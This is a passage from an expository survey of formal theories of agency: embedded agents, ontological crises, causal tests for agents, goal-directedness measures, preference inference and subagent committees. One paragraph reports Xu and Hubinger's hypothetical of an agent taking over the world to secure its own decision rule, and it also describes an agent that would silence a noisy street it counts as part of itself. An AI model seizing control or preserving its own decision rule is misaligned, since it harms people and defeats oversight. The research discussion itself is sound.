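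For animals, it isn't clear which rewards come from outside. Intrinsic motivation leads an organism to do something for its own sake. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, take an evolutionary perspective and find no firm feature that separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals, only a continuum. The boundary doesn't separate them either, because an animal's brain produces both the signals that make food rewarding and those that make play rewarding. Both kinds are inside a boundary drawn around the body and outside one drawn around the part of the brain that learns from them.

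Engineers face a similar choice when they build software agents from a language model. The model writes text, and a program called the runtime turns that text into actions such as web searches. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the line between them the Cartesian cut. The runtime usually controls memory and permissions and decides when to stop, and it can also contain the criterion for success. The paper lists goal setting among the functions that may sit outside the model, and it predicts that training on the results of actions will move more control inside. But the paper is about control and doesn't define preferences or utility, so it has only limited bearing on goals. If a runtime stops searching for flights at the first one under £200, the model and runtime together behave like a satisficer, but this doesn't tell us whether the model would have kept looking for a cheaper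 flight.

### An agent with no protected interior

In all these cases the modeller moves the boundary, but the agent remains separate from its world. Orseau and Ring, who also devised the delusion box, remove the boundary almost entirely in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012).

The first of two steps is to store the agent's program and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. The agent is then no longer guaranteed to do well in every environment, because for any given reinforcement-learning agent there is an environment that detects its program and gives it zero reward forever, while giving every other agent the maximum.

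The second step makes the environment run the program as well. There is then no separate computer on which the agent thinks, and the agent has only as much memory and time as its surroundings allow. A designer chooses an initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, and the laws of the environment determine what happens next. The value of a history is

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [γ_t · u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)],

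where the sum is over all possible π_t. The environment, ρ, gives the probability of each π_t, given everything before it (π_<t), γ_t is the weight of step t, and u is the utility of the history so far. The optimal agent is the initial program with the highest value.

This formula contains no actions or observations, so u ranges over the history of π_t instead. At the first step π_t is the agent's program, but the program may soon spread, move or break up. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later π_t as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function uses, which can be the whole environment.

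The example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a block of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart. Suppose ten steps have equal weight, and a glider will hit the heart's original position at step 4. One program stays where it is, while another moves the heart out of the way at step 2, and the heart survives to the end.

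| | Window on the original cells | Window on the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move | 0.1 | 1 |

If the window covers only the original cells, a heart that has moved counts as lost, so the best program stays put and dies. With a window that covers the whole grid, the best program escapes, but an identical pattern on the far side would count just as well as the agent's own heart. A designer who wants this particular heart to survive needs a utility function that can follow it, which requires some account of what makes it the same heart at different times.

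The utility function belongs to whoever selects the initial program, π₁, and need not appear anywhere in the program itself. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice. Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are also part of the environment. They leave open whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, in the utility function or somewhere else.

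An agent of this kind may also have to reason about its own later versions as ordinary objects in the world. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that models such an agent in formal logic. They show that a naive approach can let the agent put off an important task forever. For example, the agent may leave the task to its next version because it has proved that this version will do it, and the next version can reason the same way. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by scoring each program according to what happens when the environment runs it, so a program that procrastinates gets a low score, but the difficulty then falls to whoever has to work out the scores.

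### Recovering a boundary inside the environment

An agent embedded in its environment can still have a boundary. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with an environment that can carry out any computation and in which every cell obeys the same local rule. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The agent is an automaton within this environment, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

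In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The next state of a three-by-three block therefore depends on the block and the 16 cells around it. Its state two steps ahead depends on the block and the 40 nearest cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some number of steps, the surrounding cells that determine the internal state are exactly the input cells, then the usual model applies, in which the agent receives observations, updates its internal state and acts on a partially observable environment.

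The condition is strict. If the automaton takes input only from its left side, gliders that hit it from the right can change its internal state without passing through the input. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, even though it is still a valid piece of the environment.

An embedded agent always has fewer internal states than its environment, so there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce. This limits what it can do without giving it a goal. The input may include a reward, but it need not, and Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective of their own, which they call interactivity:

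interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour here means the sequence of inputs and outputs, and K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. An endless string of zeros scores almost nothing because it is simple. Random coin tosses also score almost nothing, because knowing the past doesn't help to predict them. If the last 1,000 symbols were random bits and the next 1,000 repeat them exactly, the score is close to 1,000 bits.

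This objective ranks the observations and actions that cross the boundary. If the modeller moves the input cells, the same agent produces a different sequence and may get a different score. The objective also doesn't require an outside world, and Lewandowski and colleagues tested agents that observed only their own actions. Because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable in general, their experiments used prediction errors instead. A deep linear network kept its score up by producing a wave that kept changing in a learnable way. A more common type of network, with nonlinear units, failed to do so. Lewandowski and colleagues offer the objective as a test of whether an agent can keep learning, and it is convenient for that purpose. An agent with this as its only goal would have no reason to care what was beyond its input cells, except as material for prediction.

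### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent may also find that it was wrong about what the world contains. Suppose the heating controller's utility function refers to the temperature of a room, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The controller then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its old utility function assigns no number to anything in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

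An agent that values only its percepts doesn't have this problem, because its sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds that solution unsatisfactory, since the people who build an agent usually want it to change the world and not just its input. He instead looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state n is then

U_new(n) = Σ φ(o | n) · U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

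For example, suppose the old model has two states, warm (utility 1) and cold (utility 0). The new model has a third state, mild, which φ maps half to warm and half to cold. Mild then has utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The method finds φ by comparing predictions. The agent can predict the effect of an action directly in its new model, or it can translate its present state into the old model, predict the effect there, and translate the result back with a second map. De Blanc adds up the KL divergences between the direct and indirect predictions, for every action and in both directions, plus similar terms for what the agent's sensors will show. He then chooses the pair of maps with the lowest total.

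He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent at first thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one and divided the middle position about equally between the two old interior positions. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, which is what most people would expect.

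The corridor is a favourable case because the goal is easy to recognise from what the agent sees and does. The method has more trouble with a preference that affects neither. For example, the walker prefers granite kerbs to concrete ones that feel the same through the cane. If the two kinds of kerb also behave the same way, swapping them in φ changes no predictions. The correct map and the swapped one then have the same score, so the method could reverse the walker's preference. This could happen even if the new model were an exact copy of the old one, because de Blanc requires φ to use only the structure of the states and ignore their names.

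The utility of 0.5 for a mild room is also hard to justify from the old utility function, which didn't cover mild rooms. A utility of 1 would also be consistent with that function, and might be right if the owner wanted warmth to stop the pipes freezing. Suppose the controller can choose between a mild room for certain and a 60% chance of a warm room, with a cold room otherwise. It takes the gamble if a mild room has a utility of 0.5, but chooses the mild room if that utility is 1.

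De Blanc presents his method as a start. It is ad hoc, works only for models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, so the agent can revise everything it believes about the world except where its own boundary lies.

### An agent that counts everything as itself

The four types of utility function in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* depend on the boundary between agent and world. If an agent decides that this boundary was a mistake and comes to regard itself as the whole universe, then in its view nothing is outside it and nothing crosses its boundary.

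| Utility function over | What is left to rank |
|---|---|
| Environment states | A single empty state |
| Observations | Nothing, because nothing comes in |
| Actions | Nothing, because nothing goes out |
| Internal states | Everything |

A designer might build an agent that values only its own inner peace, expecting it to take little interest in the rest of the world. If the agent then counts the rest of the world as internal, a noisy street becomes a disturbance in its own mind, and it has a reason to silence the street. Xu and Hubinger describe a related case, with no change of boundary, in which an agent values the form of its own decision rule but chooses actions for their consequences. They expect such an agent to take over the world to keep that rule secure, unless it cares only about the present moment.

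Whether redrawing the boundary has this effect depends on how the utility function specifies the variables it ranks. If it specifies "whatever is inside me", the goal changes whenever the agent changes its mind about what is inside. If it specifies a fixed list, such as the contents of certain memory chips, the agent can consider the whole universe part of itself and still care only about those chips. But a fixed list has the same weakness as the window on the heart's original cells. If the owner moves the agent's program to a new computer, the agent will have no reason to care about its inner peace, which will then depend on chips that aren't on the list.

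## Can experiments show what a system is trying to achieve?

Someone who only watches an agent usually can't tell which variables it values, as Xu and Hubinger argued with the example of Alice. An experimenter can also change how the world works and check whether the agent changes its behaviour in response. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

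For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

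A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The table shows what happens if the experimenter moves the cheese, changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, or does both.

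| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese will go left if either change is made alone and right if both are made. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right also gets the cheese 70% of the time in the first row. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them there, but the clockwork mouse keeps rolling right when the cheese moves.

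The real mouse needs a chance to find out about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new arrangement for many trials and looks at what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese in a single trial, without the mouse's knowledge, would show nothing about what it wants.

Kenton and colleagues represent the experiment with a mechanised causal graph. Its ordinary part has an arrow from the mouse's choice to the mouse's position, and another from that position to whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each of these three variables also has a mechanism variable for the rule that governs it. The three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. The decision rule responds to changes in the other two, so the graph has an arrow from each of them to the decision rule. To find such arrows, the paper's first algorithm takes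 two variables at a time, fixes all the others, varies one of the pair and draws an arrow if the other changes.

### Separating ends from means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The experimenter can confirm this by cutting the link in the graph between the mouse's position and getting the cheese, so that the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it lands. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to something else. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse's response to the placement of the cheese can't be for the sake of anything later.

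In the second check, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse should then stop responding to the placement of the cheese, because its choice no longer makes a difference. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes both checks. Their second algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

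The same method could distinguish the two heating controllers, one of which values a reading of 20 and the other a room at 20 degrees. The switch affects the room, and the room affects the next reading. Suppose the experimenter fixes the reading at 20 whatever the temperature, and rewires the heater so that switching it on cools the room. The controller that values the room should reverse how it uses the switch, while the one that values readings has no reason to change. But the test requires each controller to have information about the rewiring, and a controller that learns about the room only from its sensor can't detect the change once the reading is fixed.

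Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct graph under five assumptions:

- After any change that the experimenter makes, every agent chooses what maximises its expected utility.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise, the controller that values readings might start using the switch differently for no reason, and appear to care about the room.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the terminal way.
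- The experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable.
- Each agent has its own connected group of decisions and utilities, separate from those of other agents.

They consider the last assumption the most restrictive. If a person and a robot share a single utility, the algorithm reports one agent instead of two. If an agent can affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its policy, the algorithm wrongly classifies the first agent's decision as a chance event.

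The assumption that the system maximises utility is also strong. A mouse that wants the cheese but is slow to learn about the ice would look much like one that doesn't want the cheese.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose heaters cooled rooms instead of warming them. An ordinary thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, making the room even colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew this about the heaters would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

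Kenton and colleagues make the same claim about reinforcement learning. A trained policy is usually fixed, so it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process does adapt, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

On this account, the goal of a warm room belongs to the larger system of thermostat and designers, and the thermostat is their means to it. That seems right for an ordinary thermostat. But consider one with an extra circuit that checks whether the room warms up when the heater is on, and reverses the switch if it doesn't. This thermostat would cope with the new heaters without any help from its designers, even though its wiring is as fixed as before. A trained policy that takes account of the results of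 its recent actions could pass the test in the same way. (Kenton and colleagues say only that trained policies fail in general.)

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

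| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the modeller leaves out a utility, the variables that directly affect it get the utility label instead. When the modeller leaves out a decision, the variables it directly affects get the decision label.

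Changing a model's level of detail can even change the number of agents in it. In an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction from the critic and a critic whose goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent, whose goal is reward.

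Leaving out part of a system's history can hide what the system is trying to achieve. Some researchers proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this removes the incentive depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit the model to past data, a change in how recommendations influence people will change its predictions, and the recommender's policy will adapt. The recommender and its data collection together then pass the test for trying to influence people, although a diagram of the recommender alone would suggest otherwise.

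### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.) For example, the location of the cheese could equally be a mechanism, which the experimenter sets for a long series of trials, or an ordinary variable, which the mouse sees at the start of each trial. A mouse that always goes to the cheese responds to its location in both cases, but the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller has labelled the location as a mechanism.

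They propose a graded measure that doesn't need this label. It is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

MacDermott and colleagues use a version of the maze with no ice, where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse sees where it is. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. Many decision rules would succeed 80% of the time. To avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success, they use the most random of these rules as the prediction. This rule gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the goal.

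With β = ln 2, the weights are 2 for going towards the cheese and 1/2 for going away, so the predicted chance of going towards it is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves under this prediction, minus the average under a coin toss:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the same utility function with a negative β. Multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't affect the score, and a system always scores 0 for anything it can't influence.

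MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, in which an agent must reach the far corner while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. For the reward that the policy was designed to maximise, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did. An observer who relied on the best-predicting utility function would therefore have inferred a narrower goal than the one the policy was designed for.

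The measure can also fail to distinguish a means from an end. If the heating controller's switch affects the reading only through the room's temperature, a controller that values only the reading must score at least as high for the temperature as for the reading. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any variables that screen off a decision from its target. Kenton and colleagues' test can separate the two by cutting the link between the temperature and the reading, at least if the controller can learn about the change.

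The choice of variables still matters. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly what it does. If the modeller leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the system's score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. They add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. Measuring the score under interventions might solve this problem, and would bring back part of the earlier approach.

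### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether one can consistently describe a machine's physical states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices, regardless of how the machine came to exist. They define a machine as a set of internal states, a rule for updating the state after each input, and a rule that gives an output for each state.

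The interpretation consists of a decision problem and a map from the machine's internal states to beliefs about the problem's hidden states. The decision problem includes the hidden states, a model of how they change and produce inputs, and a reward. When an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the belief attached to the new state must follow from the previous belief and the input by Bayes' rule. Each output must also be the best action for the current belief. If both conditions hold, Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the decision problem together an agent.

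Suppose a thermostat has two internal states and remembers only whether its last reading was warm or cold. It can't be interpreted as estimating whether it is winter from readings that are right 80% of the time. If winter starts at even odds, one cold reading raises its probability to 0.8 and a second to 0.94. But the thermostat is in the same internal state after one cold reading as after two, and one state can represent only one belief.

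A simpler interpretation works, in which the hidden state is the room's present temperature, the sensor is always right, and the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone. The thermostat's state after a cold reading then represents certainty that the room is cold, and switching on the heat is the best response. So the thermostat that fails Kenton and colleagues' test can still be half of an agent in this sense.

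The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, because the conditions concern only the machine and not its real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo's approach therefore differs from the early literature on the free energy principle, which derives an organism's model from its actual environment. An observer using their approach could interpret the same thermostat as believing that a cold reading indicates a hot room, and as wanting to heat hot rooms.

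An even less informative interpretation has only one hidden state and a reward of zero for everything. The machine then has nothing to learn and all outputs are equally good, so every machine meets both conditions. To separate agents from other machines, the definition would need to limit which decision problems count. Biehl and Virgo offer the definition only as an example of the kind of answer they want. It also excludes machines that update their beliefs only approximately, as people presumably do.

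### Goals that fit any behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a follow-up to this work, interprets a system's outward behaviour without reference to its internal states. Behaviour alone can never rule out a reward of zero for everything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much worse if the observer doesn't know how rational the system is.

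We can divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Here are four explanations of a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for getting the cheese | Picks the best action |
| −1 for getting the cheese | Picks the worst action |
| 0 for everything | Goes to the cheese whatever the reward is |
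| 1 for each move that the mouse in fact makes | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

In fact, any reward function at all fits, because it can go with a planner that ignores it.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose somebody has a short program for the true planner and reward. A few more lines will run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy. From the policy, a few more lines give either of the last two explanations in the table. So these explanations are always nearly as simple as the simplest one. The second explanation is nearly as simple as the first because it only adds two minus signs, so simplicity can't show whether the mouse likes cheese or hates it. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language,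 since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true explanation of human behavior to be more complex than the empty ones. It would have to describe human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay, and why this effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this informally and don't prove it.

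This is a problem for Xu and Hubinger's hope that the simplest description will reveal what an agent values. For example, Alice could value doing whatever someone who cared about the real world would do. That value takes hardly any longer to describe than caring about the real world.

Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing an agent in more environments doesn't necessarily reveal what it wants. If the experimenter moves the cheese, a mouse that likes cheese and plans well will follow it, and so will a mouse that hates cheese and always picks its worst option. The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* would label the cheese as a utility in both cases, but we can conclude that the mouse likes it only if we assume that agents maximise their utility. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because observations alone can't establish them. People must share some of these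 assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

An observer who knows a rational agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system maximises a known utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the system.

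In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on unobserved factors. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. The two models below make all the same predictions for patients who don't take the second drug, but predict different success rates for those who do.

| The system's model | Treatment 0, ordinary patients | Treatment 1, ordinary patients | Treatment 0, with the drug | Treatment 1, with the drug |
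|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will keep choosing treatment 1, and a system with the second will switch to treatment 0. Both have the same goal and have behaved identically so far. An unexpected choice in new conditions is therefore weak evidence that a system had a different goal all along.

Observation does limit what the system could believe. In this example, it could believe that treatment 1 is anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better for patients on the drug. The limits are tighter if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 90% of ordinary patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. With treatment 1, 80% of all patients have that blood pressure and do well, and with treatment 0, 40% have it and do badly. Once everyone takes the drug, treatment 1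 will work for at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%, so the system must prefer treatment 1.

### Does dependence on a frame make goals arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues start from an existing definition of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that applying each of these four conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

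Jiang showed that the position of the boundary affects even an agent's optimal value function, but the boundary isn't the only choice that matters. Whether a system counts as the source of an action depends on which causal variables the model includes, although a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball clearly isn't the source of its own fall. An observer also needs some principle for excluding trivial goals, because any system with outputs can have a goal in some sense. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A policy that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change. *Discovering Agents* faces the same difficulty with the mouse that sees the cheese.

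Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument, which is philosophical and not a formal proof, shows that different frames can give different answers, but not that every frame is as good as any other. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but these speeds aren't arbitrary, because physics has a rule for converting between them. A theory of frames for agency would need similar rules, and nobody has worked them out in general.

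The conversion is easy in some cases. The three models of the thermometer describe the same designer's work in more or less detail, and the labels change predictably when the modeller leaves out a variable. The thermostat on its own and the thermostat with its designers are different systems, so only one of them being an agent isn't a contradiction. People who prefer different frames can also agree about every experiment and still disagree about which system to call an agent. For example, they can all accept that today's thermostat would make a cold room colder if heaters worked in reverse, and that designers who knew this would build a different one.

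Within a frame, a claim about goals can be plainly wrong. If the clockwork mouse is trying to get the cheese, in the sense of *Discovering Agents*, then it should turn left when the cheese moves left, but the mouse won't turn.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating a system as an agent is justified when it is useful, such as for prediction. By that standard, the best frame depends on the question. It is better to consider the thermostat alone when predicting what will happen tonight if the heater is faulty, but to include the designers when predicting what thermostats will be like in ten years.

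## Whose goals are they when agents contain other agents?

Treating a thermostat and its designers as one agent puts a smaller system inside a larger one. In bodies, firms and committees, the smaller systems may have goals of their own. Blankets and Cartesian frames both let a modeller draw a boundary around the whole, around each part, or both. They describe what the whole can do, but they don't supply its preferences.

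### Blankets inside blankets

Suppose the unheated house contains a fridge. The fridge's casing screens the food from the room, and the wall of the house screens both the room and the food from the weather. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark describes living things in the same way, with blanketed systems nested inside larger ones. A cell's blanket can be inside an organ's, which is inside the organism's.

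What counts as an action depends on the level. When a heart muscle cell contracts, it pulls on its neighbours, so the contraction is an active state of the cell. For the animal it is an internal state, because the animal acts on the world only through its outer boundary.

Giving every part of an agent a preference doesn't give the whole agent one. Suppose the biceps and the triceps each have a prior preference, in the sense of active inference, for being contracted half the time. The arm swings if they take turns, but stiffens and then goes limp if they contract and relax together. Both patterns match each muscle's preference exactly, so those preferences don't determine which pattern the arm prefers.

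### Subagents and teams

Garrabrant and colleagues define subagents for Cartesian frames, the tables that pair an agent's options with those of its environment. A personal assistant can be a subagent of a firm and of its sales department without being a subagent of its finance department.

An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, for example because it has made a commitment. In one example, a driver can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, the highway is always worth 5, and the country road is always worth 6. This driver never takes the highway, because the country road is better in any weather. If the driver rules out the country road, the highway becomes the best choice in rain. The smaller agent's choices can therefore reveal a preference for the highway over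 the seaside road in rain, which the larger agent's choices never reveal.

A multiplicative subagent is more like a member of a team. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, another essay in Garrabrant's series, gives the example of a football player. In the player's frame, teammates' choices belong to the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained in two steps. The whole agent first commits to a subset of its options, and the modeller then moves part of the remaining choice into the environment.

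The team operation in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* combines agents into a larger agent. In one example, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and each world records who voted for it. Jack's frame has two rows for his own vote and four columns for the other two votes, and Kate's has the same shape. The team of Jack and Kate has four rows, one for each pair of votes. Its two columns are the environments that fit both members' frames, one for each way Luke can vote.

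If Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to have a party, Jack can't guarantee one, because Kate and Luke may both vote against it. But Jack and Kate together can guarantee or prevent one, so as a team they control whether there is a party, although neither does alone.

The members' frames don't always determine how much the team controls. Suppose the worlds record only whether the party happens. Jack then faces three kinds of environment: the party happens whatever he votes, it doesn't happen whatever he votes, or it depends on his vote. If the rules change so that a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or one of the three voters becomes dictator, Jack and Kate still have the same frames. But their team can no longer guarantee a party, because Luke might become the dictator and vote against it.

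The operation also requires the members to be separate agents. If Jack were teamed with himself, the team would have the option of voting both for and against the party. That is impossible, so the team's frame contains no worlds.

None of this shows whether the team wants a party. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework combines actions, whereas social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, combines preferences. They leave open how closely a group's values match those of its members.

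### A majority without a utility function

Voting is an obvious way to combine preferences, but it can fail even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose three friends are planning a day out.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | Castle | Zoo |
| Ben | Castle | Zoo | Beach |
| Cleo | Zoo | Beach | Castle |

Ana and Cleo prefer the beach to the castle, Ana and Ben prefer the castle to the zoo, and Ben and Cleo prefer the zoo to the beach. A utility function for the majority would need u(beach) > u(castle) > u(zoo) > u(beach), which is impossible.

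If the group follows these preferences, it can lose money. Suppose it holds tickets for the beach and will pay £1 to exchange any tickets for ones that the majority prefers. It exchanges the beach tickets for zoo tickets, the zoo tickets for castle tickets, and the castle tickets for beach tickets, paying £1 each time. It ends up with the tickets it started with and £3 less.

The friends could instead vote on two places and then put the winner against the third. Whichever place enters last will win. For example, if the first vote is between the castle and the beach, the beach wins and then loses to the zoo. So the trip to the zoo may reveal more about whoever arranged the votes than about the group. Adding up the friends' utilities would give a consistent ranking, but we can't compare one person's utility with another's using only their rankings.

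### Two members with a veto

A group can avoid cycles by changing its plans only when everyone agrees. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Both would accept a swap from any other pizza to one with both toppings. But the first would veto a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second would veto the reverse.

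The committee's final choice therefore depends on where it starts. If it starts with plain cheese, it will take whichever single topping it is offered first and keep it until someone offers both toppings.

The committee's preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent between the toppings. Suppose a topping is worth 1 to the member who likes it, and an extra pound is worth 0.1 to each member. An indifferent agent would give up pepperoni for mushroom plus a pound. The committee refuses, because the member who likes pepperoni would lose 1 and gain 0.1. It also refuses to give up mushroom for pepperoni plus a pound. Describing its preferences therefore takes a pair of utility functions rather than one.

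Wentworth argues that a committee whose members all have a veto can represent any preferences without cycles, if there are finitely many options. The pizza example needs two members, and other preferences may need more. This doesn't show that the members exist, because one person who always sticks with the pizza in front of them could make the same choices. The "members" might be only a convenient way to describe that person. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour does come from several internal agents that negotiate.

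Some preferences seem incomplete because the model leaves out a variable. In another of Wentworth's examples, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. As with the person who wants coffee after tea and tea after coffee, recording the previous step in each state makes the preferences consistent. But the traveller can't get from "New York via Washington" to "New York via Philadelphia", so never has to choose between them. Wentworth thinks financial markets work similarly. How a market trades depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and it can't choose between two distributions of wealth the way it chooses between goods.

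He originally held that a committee like this needn't waste any opportunities. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he retracts that claim, after a colleague persuaded him that the members could do better by making a contract. The new example has two people, David and John, with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
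| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

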